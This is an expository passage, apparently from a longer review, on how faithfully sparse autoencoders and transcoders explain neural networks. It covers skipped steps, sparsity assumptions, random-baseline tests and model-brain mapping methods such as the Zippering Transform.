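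Another proposal is to let each feature write only to a few nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take less compute. The limit would prevent the longest shortcuts, but it wouldn't have helped with the XOR network, where the shortcut skips only one layer.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

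A language model has no known circuit to compare with, so the same researchers looked for indirect signs. They first trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and on average about 12 to 15 active in each. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. The per-layer transcoders, which they also trained jointly, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. This rules out the explanation that GPT-2's early activations need more features.

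They then traced circuits in Gemma 2 2B using existing per-layer transcoders and an existing CLT. The prompts included memorised passages, ordinary sentences and some that the researchers wrote. They added up how much the features in each layer contributed to the model's most likely next token. With the per-layer transcoders, the total grew steadily from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, almost all of it came from the first two layers.

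We would expect both results if the CLT skips steps. But a CLT is supposed to represent a persistent signal by the first feature in the chain, so even a perfectly faithful one should shift some of the credit to early layers. Neither experiment shows how much of the shift is legitimate. The Gemma comparison is also less controlled than the GPT-2 one, because different people trained its two explainers.

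A more detailed case came from the MIT licence, a software licence that Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features worked together. One promoted forms of "sell", and the other responded to lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more of them. The CLT had no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its circuit ran mostly from features for individual tokens in the first two layers straight to the answer, as if the model were looking up a memorised phrase.

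On other text, the verb features became active at the expected place in 11 of 20 prompts containing lists of verbs and in none of 20 prompts without them. Pushing the features in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar change occurred with a licence that the researchers had made up. This is fairly good evidence that Gemma can use information about verb form at that stage, which the CLT leaves out. It is weaker evidence that the per-layer circuit as a whole is right. The researchers acknowledge that Gemma might be using a lookup table and that the per-layer transcoders might have added structure that Gemma doesn't have.

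### Does a missing step matter?

One reader objected that the XOR experiment never showed the CLT giving a wrong answer. The reader cared about a false mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. A hand-made shortcut shows what could happen. Add together the four features

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\right)$$

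with one feature for each choice of signs. Their sum equals *i* on all 16 original inputs. Now let *a* be 1.5, *b* be −1.5, and *c* and *d* both be 1. The original network computes *e* = 2 and so *i* = 1, but the four features add up to 0. This isn't the CLT that the researchers trained, but it has the same missing layer, and nothing in the original data could reveal the difference.

The researchers replied that an explainer could predict perfectly on new inputs and still not be faithful. For example, two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Another reader asked whether the missing step mattered, since a single layer can compute the same function. The researchers answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solves a problem, and that model uses two steps.

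Each side is right for some uses of the circuit. A shortcut that never fails is harmless for predicting outputs. But the circuit must include the intermediate step if someone wants to change the model's behaviour by blocking *e*, or to check whether a model works through a sum instead of recalling the answer. In the XOR network, the shortcut wrongly predicts the effect of blocking *e*, even on the original 16 inputs.

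Accuracy on ordinary data won't help researchers choose between the two kinds of transcoder for such purposes. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs reproduced a language model's most likely next token more often than per-layer transcoders did. The largest CLT for their 18-layer model did so on about half of the test prompts. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), the two kinds performed about equally well when they replaced MLP layers in an image model. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced only late layers and got worse when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image. The paper continues with CLTs because they explicitly show what one layer contributes to another, but the CLT got those contributions wrong in the XOR network.

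CLTs remain in use, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training them and tracing circuits. The XOR result doesn't mean every such circuit is false. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in the original language model, the effects generally agreed with their graphs in direction and pattern, with some deviations. Those experiments test the steps in a graph. To find a missing step, a researcher also has to intervene on parts of the model that the graph leaves out, such as the MLP output of a layer where the CLT has few active features.

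## When the explainer assumes the wrong sparsity

There are infinitely many ways to write a vector of 256 numbers as a sum of 8,192 features. An explainer with more features than the vector has entries therefore needs a rule for choosing among these sums, usually to use as few features as possible. This rule finds the target's own sum only if the target also combines few features at a time.

Neuroscientists adopted this rule long before AI researchers did. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why neurons in V1 respond best to small striped patches. They cut photographs of nature into small pieces and looked for a set of patterns *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on that could rebuild any piece *x* from only a few patterns. In its simplest form, this method, called sparse coding, minimises

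$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \beta \sum_i |a_i|$$

Here *aᵢ* is the amount of pattern *i*, and the two terms balance accuracy against sparsity, as in a transcoder's loss. The patterns they found were striped patches that varied in position, angle and size, much like those that V1 neurons respond to most strongly. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, SAEs take the same approach, with a network's activations in place of photographs.

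The sparsity assumption is plausible for photographs, because a small piece of one usually contains only a few edges. For language models, the argument depends on superposition, which works only if few concepts are present at a time. But superposition is a hypothesis about what the activations contain. A transcoder also assumes that the layer's computation splits into a few active parts on each input, although ordinary and gated MLP layers don't limit how many neurons can be active.

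### The absolute-value experiment

Olah built a tiny target to find out whether this assumption can mislead an explainer that otherwise has the right form. The target takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The target is a ReLU network with two units for each input. A transcoder is also a ReLU network, so it can copy the target exactly. In the basic version of the experiment, where each input was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, the transcoder learned almost exactly the target's units.

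Olah then made one input, *p* = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], appear repeatedly in the training data. The target has no special unit for *p*. It simply uses the positive units for the first three inputs, so a faithful transcoder needs three active features. But a single feature can produce the same output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

With λ = 1 and *b* = 2, for example, this feature has an activation of 1 at *p* and writes [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …]. Olah used a tanh sparsity penalty, like the one for CLTs. If the penalty for each feature is tanh(activation × decoder length), the total is 3 tanh(1), or about 2.28, for the three faithful features and tanh(√3), or about 0.94, for the memorising feature. Both versions give the correct output for *p*, so the sparsity penalty favours the memorising feature.

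The transcoder learned the memorising feature when *p* made up only 5% of the data. Its features for the first three inputs also changed so that they output zero at *p*. A hand-made example shows how this change can cause errors on other inputs. Suppose ReLU(*x*₁) becomes ReLU(*x*₁ − ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₃), and the other two features change in the same way. All three are then zero at *p*, and they still work when one of the three inputs is positive and the other two are zero. But for the input [1, 1, 0, 0, …], they output [½, ½, 0, 0, …] instead of the target's [1, 1, 0, 0, …], and the memorising feature adds nothing.

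Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product determined whether such features formed. The transcoder had the same nonlinearity and wiring as the target and could have matched it exactly, so sharing a functional form doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

Some memorising features are accurate, though. Language models do memorise some repeated text, such as software licences, and a faithful transcoder should have features for it. The transcoder's output on the repeated text is correct whether or not the target memorised it, so a researcher has to examine the target to find out.

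### Matching the Jacobian

The false feature does show up in the slopes. For the first three inputs and outputs, the Jacobians at *p* are

$$J_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{memorising}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the target, nudging *x*₂ changes only *y*₂, but in the memorising transcoder it changes all three outputs. Olah therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises the squared difference between the two Jacobians:

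$$\lVert J_{\text{target}} - J_{\text{explainer}} \rVert^2$$

Here the difference is 6, one for each wrong entry. Full Jacobians for a large layer would take a great deal of computation, so Olah multiplied both Jacobians by a random vector *v* and compared the results, which takes much less. If the entries of *v* are +1 or −1 at random, the squared difference is 12 for two of the eight possible vectors and 4 for the other six. The average is again 6, so over many training steps this method has the same effect as comparing the full Jacobians.

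This extra term, called Jacobian matching, removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly rotated relative to the target's units. Olah presents the whole experiment as preliminary and with low confidence.

A transcoder can also satisfy the new term in an unintended way, by using barely active features to correct its slopes. These features hardly change its output or its ordinary sparsity penalty. For example, the feature ReLU(10*x*₁ − 9.99) has an activation of only 0.01 when *x*₁ is 1, but its slope there is 10. Olah observed this trick, which resembles one known from research on adversarial attacks. The tanh penalty discourages it because it comes closer to counting active features, however weak they are. Olah also suggests penalising the size of each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

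Even without cheating, a perfect match may not be desirable, because superposition adds small slopes to the target's Jacobian. If the target represents a concept with ten neurons that each also help represent other concepts, Olah expects one strong direction for the concept and nine weak ones for the other things those neurons help represent. Nobody knows in advance which small slopes to leave out, so it is hard to decide what Jacobian matching should aim for.

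### A language model with known features

In Olah's target, every unit was known in advance. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built something similar for natural language. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight largest activations survive for each token:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\, \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x))$$

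Each row of *V*_in is a neuron's key, the pattern that activates it. Each column of *V*_out is a neuron's value vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The layer's output is always a sum of eight known value vectors, so they can serve as a planted truth. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A language model given short descriptions of them could predict which texts activated each one. Its accuracy was 87%, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

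Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. The SAE reconstructed the layer's output from that same output, while the transcoder predicted it from the layer's input. For each true value vector, the researchers found the most similar decoder vector in each explainer and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. If all the vectors pointed in random directions, the average would be about 0.24.

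The SAE seemed to have the advantage, because its sparsity assumption is exactly true of this layer, it could have used the true value vectors as its decoder, and its input was the same output it had to reconstruct. Korznikov and colleagues therefore credit the transcoder's success to its training objective. In their view, an SAE can reconstruct the outputs from vectors that happen to be geometrically convenient, but a transcoder must also reproduce how the layer's output depends on its input.

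To answer the objection that this transcoder has exactly the same form as the layer, Korznikov and colleagues changed the explainers' sparsity. Of the explainers in the table, BatchTopK limits the average number of active features across many tokens, and Matryoshka trains nested groups of features so that each group works without the remaining features.

| Sparsity of the explainer | Transcoder | SAE |
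|---|---|---|
| 4 active features | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active features | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 on average | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active features | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did better in every comparison, which supports the proposed explanation. But the changes of form were small. Every transcoder still had the layer's width and a single step of filters followed by a threshold, so the experiment provides little evidence about gated layers.

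The results also show that a transcoder can fit a layer's output almost perfectly and still fail to recover much of the planted truth. With the correct form, width and sparsity, the transcoder's error was only about 1% of the variation in the layer's output. But the average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the average for the keys was only 0.564. These averages may combine many good matches with many failures.

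Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of about 8%. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and one dense neuron combined body parts, verbs and expressions of time. A sparse explainer fitted to the dense layer might find the original sparse neurons and describe very well what the layer represents, but it would be less accurate about how the layer computes its output.

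### Too few or too many active features

Nobody knows the correct L0 for an ordinary language model. Researchers usually choose a value that balances sparsity against reconstruction error, but the choice also affects which features the explainer learns.

Suppose a model marks words beginning with S by adding the direction *w*₁ to the activation vector, and marks the word "short" by also adding a perpendicular direction *w*₂. The activation for "short" is then *w*₁ + *w*₂. An SAE with decoder vectors *w*₁ and *w*₂ needs two active features to reconstruct "short", while an SAE with decoder vectors *w*₁ and *w*₁ + *w*₂ needs only one, provided its "begins with S" feature is inactive on that word. Both reconstruct every word perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. If only one feature can be active at a time, only the second SAE still reconstructs every word perfectly.

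David Chanin and colleagues found such a case, which they call absorption, in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiment. A feature that was generally active on words beginning with S was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. Removing the "short" feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the first-letter direction from the "short" feature. This is strong evidence for one feature in one SAE, but the tests on real models cover only first-letter spelling.

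The same survey describes experiments in which Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso varied L0. SAEs mixed features that tend to occur together when L0 was too low, as in the "short" example, and learned other bad mixtures when it was too high. For instance, an SAE that can use more features than it needs can build *w*₁ by adding half of *w*₁ + *w*₂ to half of *w*₁ − *w*₂, though the model uses neither direction by itself. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that many commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

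Even when the true features are known, there may be no single correct L0. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes tests on synthetic data, and according to Shi and colleagues, the L0 that gave the most accurate feature directions differed from the one that best predicted when each feature was active. In the sparse transformer, explainers with sixteen active features recovered value vectors slightly better than explainers with eight, the true number.

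A sparsity penalty can also produce distinctions that aren't in the data. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues generated points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there were only two things to discover. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower total loss (error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary with two features. The result held over a wide range of penalty strengths.

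Shi and colleagues note that a language model may merge two concepts that usually occur together, in which case an SAE that also merges them would be describing the model correctly. The synthetic experiments can show that the SAE departed from the features that generated the data, but a real model may not keep those features separate.

### Features that form circles or last for many tokens

SAEs and transcoders also assume that each feature is a single direction, but some concepts seem to need more than one. Joshua Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which requires two dimensions. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of an activation from one prompt to another had most of the effect of copying the layer's whole activation.

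The sparsity penalty favors splitting such a circle into separate features. If Monday is at 0 degrees and Tuesday is at about 51 degrees on a circle of radius 1, features along the two axes need activations of 0.62 and 0.78 to represent Tuesday, for a total of 1.40. A feature that points at Tuesday needs an activation of 1. The penalty is therefore lowest when the explainer has a separate feature for each of the seven days. That explainer reconstructs every day correctly but doesn't show the circular arrangement that would let a model add three days to Tuesday by rotation.

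Bhalla and colleagues tested five kinds of SAE on curved arrangements like this in Llama 3.1 8B. The reconstructions kept improving as features were added, well past the few that would have been enough to span each arrangement, and individual features behaved like detectors for small regions of it. It is still uncertain whether the circles are truly two-dimensional features, because other researchers have produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features.

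An SAE also encodes each token separately, even though many features stay active throughout a passage. If a text is in French, the SAE has to encode this again at every token. If it can use 32 features per token and ten of them describe the passage's language, topic and style, only 22 remain for what is new at each token. An explainer that carried information forward from earlier tokens would need to encode the language only once, so part of an SAE's L0 comes from repeating information it has already encoded.

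### What a one-step encoder misses

Olshausen and Field solved a small optimisation problem for each piece of a photograph to find its activations. An SAE's encoder computes activations in one step, by multiplying its input by a matrix and applying a threshold. This is far quicker but sometimes cannot give the right activations.

In one example, three features have directions that lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ = 0. At most two are active at once, each with an activation of 1. Optimisation always finds the correct activations if it allows no negative ones. For the input *d*₁ + *d*₂, any other sum with non-negative activations would use all three features and have a higher sparsity penalty.

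A one-step encoder computes feature 1 as ReLU(*e* · *x* + *b*). The result should be 1 for *d*₁, for *d*₁ + *d*₂ and for *d*₁ + *d*₃, so *e* · *d*₂ and *e* · *d*₃ must both be zero. In a plane, this is possible only if *e* is zero. But then feature 1 has an activation of 1 on every input, including those without *d*₁. An encoder that uses *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ as its filters gets single features right, but when two features are present, it gives each of them an activation of only ½.

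More dimensions help, but a linear map needs many more than sparse optimisation does. Shi and colleagues report that for a linear map to recover every combination of active features, the width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. For sparse optimisation, the width can grow roughly in proportion to that number.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) measures how much of SAEs' failure on new combinations of known variables comes from the encoder. Keeping an SAE's trained decoder but replacing its encoder with an iterative method closed only part of the gap to full sparse coding. The decoder was also a poor dictionary, though a useful starting point. Further training from a TopK SAE's decoder raised the recovery score from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. Training from a random dictionary started at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

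Better inference has not clearly produced better features in language models. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), an SAE that took 20 steps to find its activations did slightly worse than a standard BatchTopK SAE of the same size. Its accuracy at detecting concepts with a single feature was 0.761, compared with 0.767 for the BatchTopK SAE, and its score for editing facts was 0.696, compared with 0.729. Shi and colleagues mention one possible reason. On synthetic data, some stronger encoders improved their reconstructions by exploiting overlaps between the true directions instead of recovering them.

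The one-step encoder may also be preferable when the claim is mechanistic. A neuron in an MLP layer applies one filter and one threshold to its input, or two filters if it is gated. An explainer with optimal inference might find features that are present in the activation vector but no neuron in the layer can detect.

### Comparing SAEs with random ones

If sparsity and reconstruction don't guarantee the right features, other measures might show whether an SAE has found them. Researchers commonly check whether its features are easy to describe, whether they detect known concepts and whether editing them changes the model's answers as expected. Six researchers, including the three behind the sparse transformer, tested how well SAEs with largely random parts do on these measures.

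Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested four kinds of SAE on synthetic data made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had the correct number of features and the correct L0. When some directions were much more common than others, as features are in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200.

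They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One version kept every decoder vector's cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or higher. Another froze the decoder completely, and a third froze the encoder. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. Guessing would score 0.5 on concept detection. The editing test checks, for example, whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there.

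| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection, one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Features from the version with the nearly random decoder were also almost as easy to describe as the trained SAE's, scoring 0.88 against 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. With more than 70,000 features, some will match a given concept by chance. They say they are criticizing the tests, not passing judgment on SAEs.

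This conclusion is sound, but the headline claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for concept detection, and 20 of 30 for editing.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it looks. A decoder vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that starting direction. That is a closer match than the fully trained SAE's average of 0.465 in the sparse transformer.

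Shi and colleagues also point out that even a baseline with a frozen decoder has a trained encoder, so it isn't wholly random. They add that some tests do distinguish the frozen SAEs from the trained ones. Makelov and colleagues edited a few features at a time to control how GPT-2 small works out which person in a sentence receives an object, and an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than trained SAEs.

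Later studies also find that whether trained SAEs beat random baselines depends on the test. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies two AI models of satellite data, trained SAEs reconstructed better than frozen-decoder SAEs at every L0. For one model, trained SAEs left 8.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 47% for frozen-decoder SAEs. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which studies predictions about clinical trials, SAE features matched named trial attributes much better than random directions did. But a predictor built on the SAE features was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting trial completion, a difference that could be due to chance.

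Beating a random baseline is easy. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests whether adding an SAE feature's direction to a model's activations changes its output as intended. All 15 SAEs did better than a random direction of the same size, but 13 did worse than a direction found by subtracting one average activation from another.

Another test randomizes the target instead of the explainer. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs fitted to untrained language models often have readability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs fitted to trained models. An untrained model has learned nothing about language, so its readable features must come from the text and from how a random network transforms it.

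Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that unsuitable training text leads SAEs to learn false features. They trained SAEs on text that the target model had generated, and counted features that were active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Such features were rarer than in SAEs trained on web text for five of the seven models. But the evidence is mixed, because in most models, two SAEs trained on generated text from different random starts shared fewer features than two trained on web text.

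Tests with a known answer separate trained and untrained targets much more clearly. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, fitted SAEs to a language model trained on chess moves and used the features to reconstruct the board. The best SAEs scored 0.85, and SAEs fitted to an untrained model of the same design scored 0.01. On a stricter measure, which tested how well single features identified properties of the board, the best SAEs scored only 0.48. Linear classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained far more information about the board than individual SAE features captured.

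## How flexible the mapping between explainer and target may be

In the chess experiment, linear classifiers identified properties of the board much better than single SAE features did. A single feature has to match a property by itself, whereas a linear classifier can combine hundreds of numbers with whatever weights work best. The classifier therefore allows a more flexible *mapping* between activations and the board. Mappings between an explainer and its target also vary in flexibility.

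### From one-to-one matching to a deep network

The strictest mapping pairs each unit of the explainer with one neuron of the target. Suppose two target neurons have independent, equally variable activities *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the explainer's two units have activities *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. The explainer carries the same information as the target, but none of its units has a correlation above 0.71 with either neuron, so one-to-one matching understates their agreement. One-to-one matching also requires equal numbers of units. A variant called soft matching removes this limit by letting each unit divide its match among several partners.

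A linear mapping predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of all the explainer's units. Here it recovers *x*₁ exactly, as half the sum of the two units. But it hides that each of the explainer's units mixes two signals that the target carries in separate neurons. Silencing the target's first neuron removes only *x*₁, while silencing one of the explainer's units damages both signals.

If the mapping is a deep network, it can carry out steps that the explainer lacks. For example, a neuron might fire only when exactly one of two sounds is present, while the explainer has one unit for each sound. If all four combinations are equally common, no weighted sum of the two units predicts the neuron better than the neuron's average does. A small MLP can predict it perfectly by computing the XOR, but the explainer is then credited with a computation that the mapping performed.

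Linear mappings can also succeed too easily. A transcoder feature first computes *e* · *x*, where *x* is the layer's input, and a gated layer first computes the outputs of its gate filters. Such layers usually have several times as many gate filters as *x* has entries, so unless the filters are very redundant, some weighted sum of their outputs equals *e* · *x* exactly. This is true for any direction *e*, even a random one, so a perfect linear match at this stage is no evidence that the layer detects Polish surnames. In neuroscience, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues more broadly that selecting networks by their linear regression scores has mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression.

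### Choosing a mapping to suit the goal

Most neuroscientists use linear mappings, which they defend because these mappings allow fair comparisons between sets of features, have weights that are easy to interpret, and resemble what a downstream brain area could read out. In *Beyond linear regression*, Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) reply that each of these arguments applies to only some research goals.

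| Goal | Suitable mapping |
|---|---|
| Find out whether a brain area carries any information about a feature | Any mapping that predicts new data better than chance |
| Decide which of two sets of features fits an area better | A restricted one, often linear |
| Simulate experiments on a computer | Whatever predicts most accurately |
| Interpret the weight of each feature | Linear, with features that people can name |
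| Compare two whole representations | A restricted one, often linear |

The case for restricting the mapping is clearest for the second goal. To find out whether an early or a late layer of a vision network better matches the inferior temporal cortex, a researcher should use a mapping that can't turn early features into late ones. A doctor who wants to predict from a scan whether a patient will develop Alzheimer's disease has no such reason to avoid a flexible mapping. Even the weights of a linear mapping can be misleading when the features are correlated, as they often are in brain scans.

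Ivanova and colleagues prefer measuring a mapping's complexity to asking whether it is linear. This makes sense because a linear mapping from 4,000 units has 4,000 weights for every neuron it predicts, while a curve applied to one feature may need only two or three parameters. To choose a mapping for a mechanistic claim, one also needs to know how different two systems with the same mechanism can look.

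### The mapping that two animals need

Two healthy brains of the same species are a natural example of such systems, and they don't match neuron for neuron. One person's neocortex can have twice as many neurons as another's. In 3M++, Cao and Yamins therefore allow a model only the kind of mapping that links one animal to another. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, make this idea measurable by defining the *inter-animal transform class* as the strictest set of functions that maps neural responses between the subjects of a population as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. For example, one-to-one matchings are stricter than linear mappings because they are only a small part of all linear mappings.

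A good model of the brain should then be indistinguishable from another member of the population under those same functions. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a similar standard, that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than individuals' brain activity differs from one another's.

The comparison has to run in both directions, since any two animals can be mapped either way. If a brain area carries only *x*₁ and a model carries both *x*₁ and *x*₂, the model predicts the brain area perfectly, but the brain area can't predict *x*₂, so only the mapping from brain to model reveals the extra feature. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* similarly argues that a high predictivity score is not a measure of similarity, because one system may predict another but not the reverse.

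Thobani and colleagues could not search all possible functions, so they compared several familiar mappings on how well each predicted responses across subjects and told different brain areas apart.

### What the activation function does to the comparison

Thobani and colleagues began with artificial subjects, because they could record every unit in them. Each subject was a version of AlexNet, a convolutional network, trained without labels on small images. This kind of network had predicted responses in the mouse visual cortex well. The subjects differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. They were given noise like that of real spikes, and their usual ReLU was replaced with *softplus*, ln(1 + *e*^*z*), which the model of Latimer and colleagues also uses to keep conductances positive. Thobani and colleagues recorded the subjects' responses to 10,000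 photographs, fitted the mappings on 80% of the photographs and tested them on the rest.

Linear regression predicted one subject's outputs from another's only moderately well in the middle layers, but the inputs to the softplus function were close to linearly related at every layer. The subjects' responses diverged at each activation function and converged again at the inputs of the next layer, which Thobani and colleagues call the zippering effect.

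To see why this happens, suppose two units in subject A have inputs *z*₁ and *z*₂, and one unit in subject B has input *z*₁ + *z*₂.

| Inputs in A | Outputs in A | Input in B | Output in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.31 and 0.69 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 3 and −2 | 3.05 and 0.13 | 1 | 1.31 |

The inputs in B are simply the sum of those in A. The outputs in A add up to 2.01 in the first row and 3.18 in the second, while B's output stays the same, and no fixed set of weights works for all inputs. Thobani and colleagues therefore invert the activation function, apply a linear mapping *W* and then apply the activation function again:

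$$\hat{y} = \text{softplus}\left(W\, \text{softplus}^{-1}(x)\right), \qquad \text{softplus}^{-1}(x) = \ln(e^{x} - 1)$$

Thobani and colleagues call this method the Zippering Transform. In the second row, it recovers the inputs 3 and −2, adds them and returns 1.31. They also made an approximate version for real neurons, whose activation function is unknown. This version uses a power function to bring the responses closer to a normal distribution, and an exponential in place of the final softplus.

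Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling inter-animal variability*, had already found the effect in ReLU networks. A ReLU is harder to undo because it outputs zero for every negative input. Their best mapping first predicted which units would output zero and then applied linear regression to the others.

### Prediction and the separation of layers

A mapping that makes everything look alike would be useless for identifying a brain area or a network layer. Thobani and colleagues measured how well each mapping separates layers with the silhouette score:

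$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here *a* is the average dissimilarity between one subject's layer and the same layer in other subjects, and *b* is the average dissimilarity to other layers. A very strict mapping might give *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.9, for a score of 0.22, because even matching layers appear dissimilar under it. A very flexible mapping might give *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.15, for a score of 0.33, because all layers appear similar under it. A mapping that gave *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8 would score 0.75.

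The results for the simulated subjects followed this pattern.

| Mapping | Prediction of the same layer | Separation of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | Lowest | Lowest |
| Linear regression | Moderate | Better than soft matching |
| Approximate Zippering | Better than linear regression | Better than linear regression |
| Exact Zippering | Close to the best achievable | Highest |
| Seven-layer MLP | About the same as exact Zippering | Slightly better than linear regression |

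The MLP, trained on a million response patterns, estimated the best achievable prediction. Exact Zippering predicted about as well as the MLP but distinguished layers better, because it could not transform one layer into another as flexibly. Soft matching even gave layers 2 and 3 a lower similarity score than layers 2 and 4.

Thobani and colleagues conclude that identifying mechanisms and predicting well are compatible goals, though many researchers had assumed that strict mappings are better for the first and flexible ones for the second. To identify an area, a mapping has to match it across subjects as well as distinguish it from other areas, and a mapping that predicts badly can't match it. *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, makes the same argument. The argument is convincing for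 mappings that are too strict, but beyond a certain point extra flexibility reduces the separation between areas, as it does with the MLP, so a researcher still has to find the right amount.

### Mice and humans

The mouse data came from electrodes in six visual areas of 31 mice, which saw each of 118 images 50 times. Soft matching was worst at predicting responses across mice, linear regression did substantially better, and approximate Zippering did better still. Soft matching was also worst at separating areas. This order agrees with the simulation, and Thobani and colleagues take it as a hint that the inputs to neurons in two mice are also linearly related.

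The evidence for that is fairly weak. Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues estimated that measuring similarity between animals would take at least 500 stimuli and 300 neurons from the same small region of cortex. The mouse data had 118 stimuli, and Thobani and colleagues reported only about 50 neurons per mouse and area, so they pooled data from the other mice to predict each mouse. The approximate Zippering Transform also uses a noise model suited to spike counts, which could improve its predictions even if its activation function were wrong.

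The human data were brain scans of people viewing 1,000 photographs, covering seven visual areas. Linear regression predicted best across subjects and also separated the areas best. Zippering came close but didn't improve on it, perhaps because each point in a scan averages over many neurons. Stricter mappings, including linear ones with few non-zero weights, did worse on both measures.

Mapping in both directions helped to compare models. Some networks were trained with a spatial constraint, which reproduces some of the layout of the visual cortex. Linear regression from model to brain barely distinguished them from networks without the constraint. Regression from brain to model showed large differences and favoured a moderate or fairly strong constraint. This agreed with one-to-one matching, which had already favoured the moderate version.

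The advantage is less clear in mice. Soft matching separated models more strongly when mapping from model to brain, while linear regression did so when mapping from brain to model. Averaged over both directions, the two methods separated models about equally. *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, a summary of an earlier stage of the project, reports that soft matching did better for some pairs of models.

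### What the method assumes

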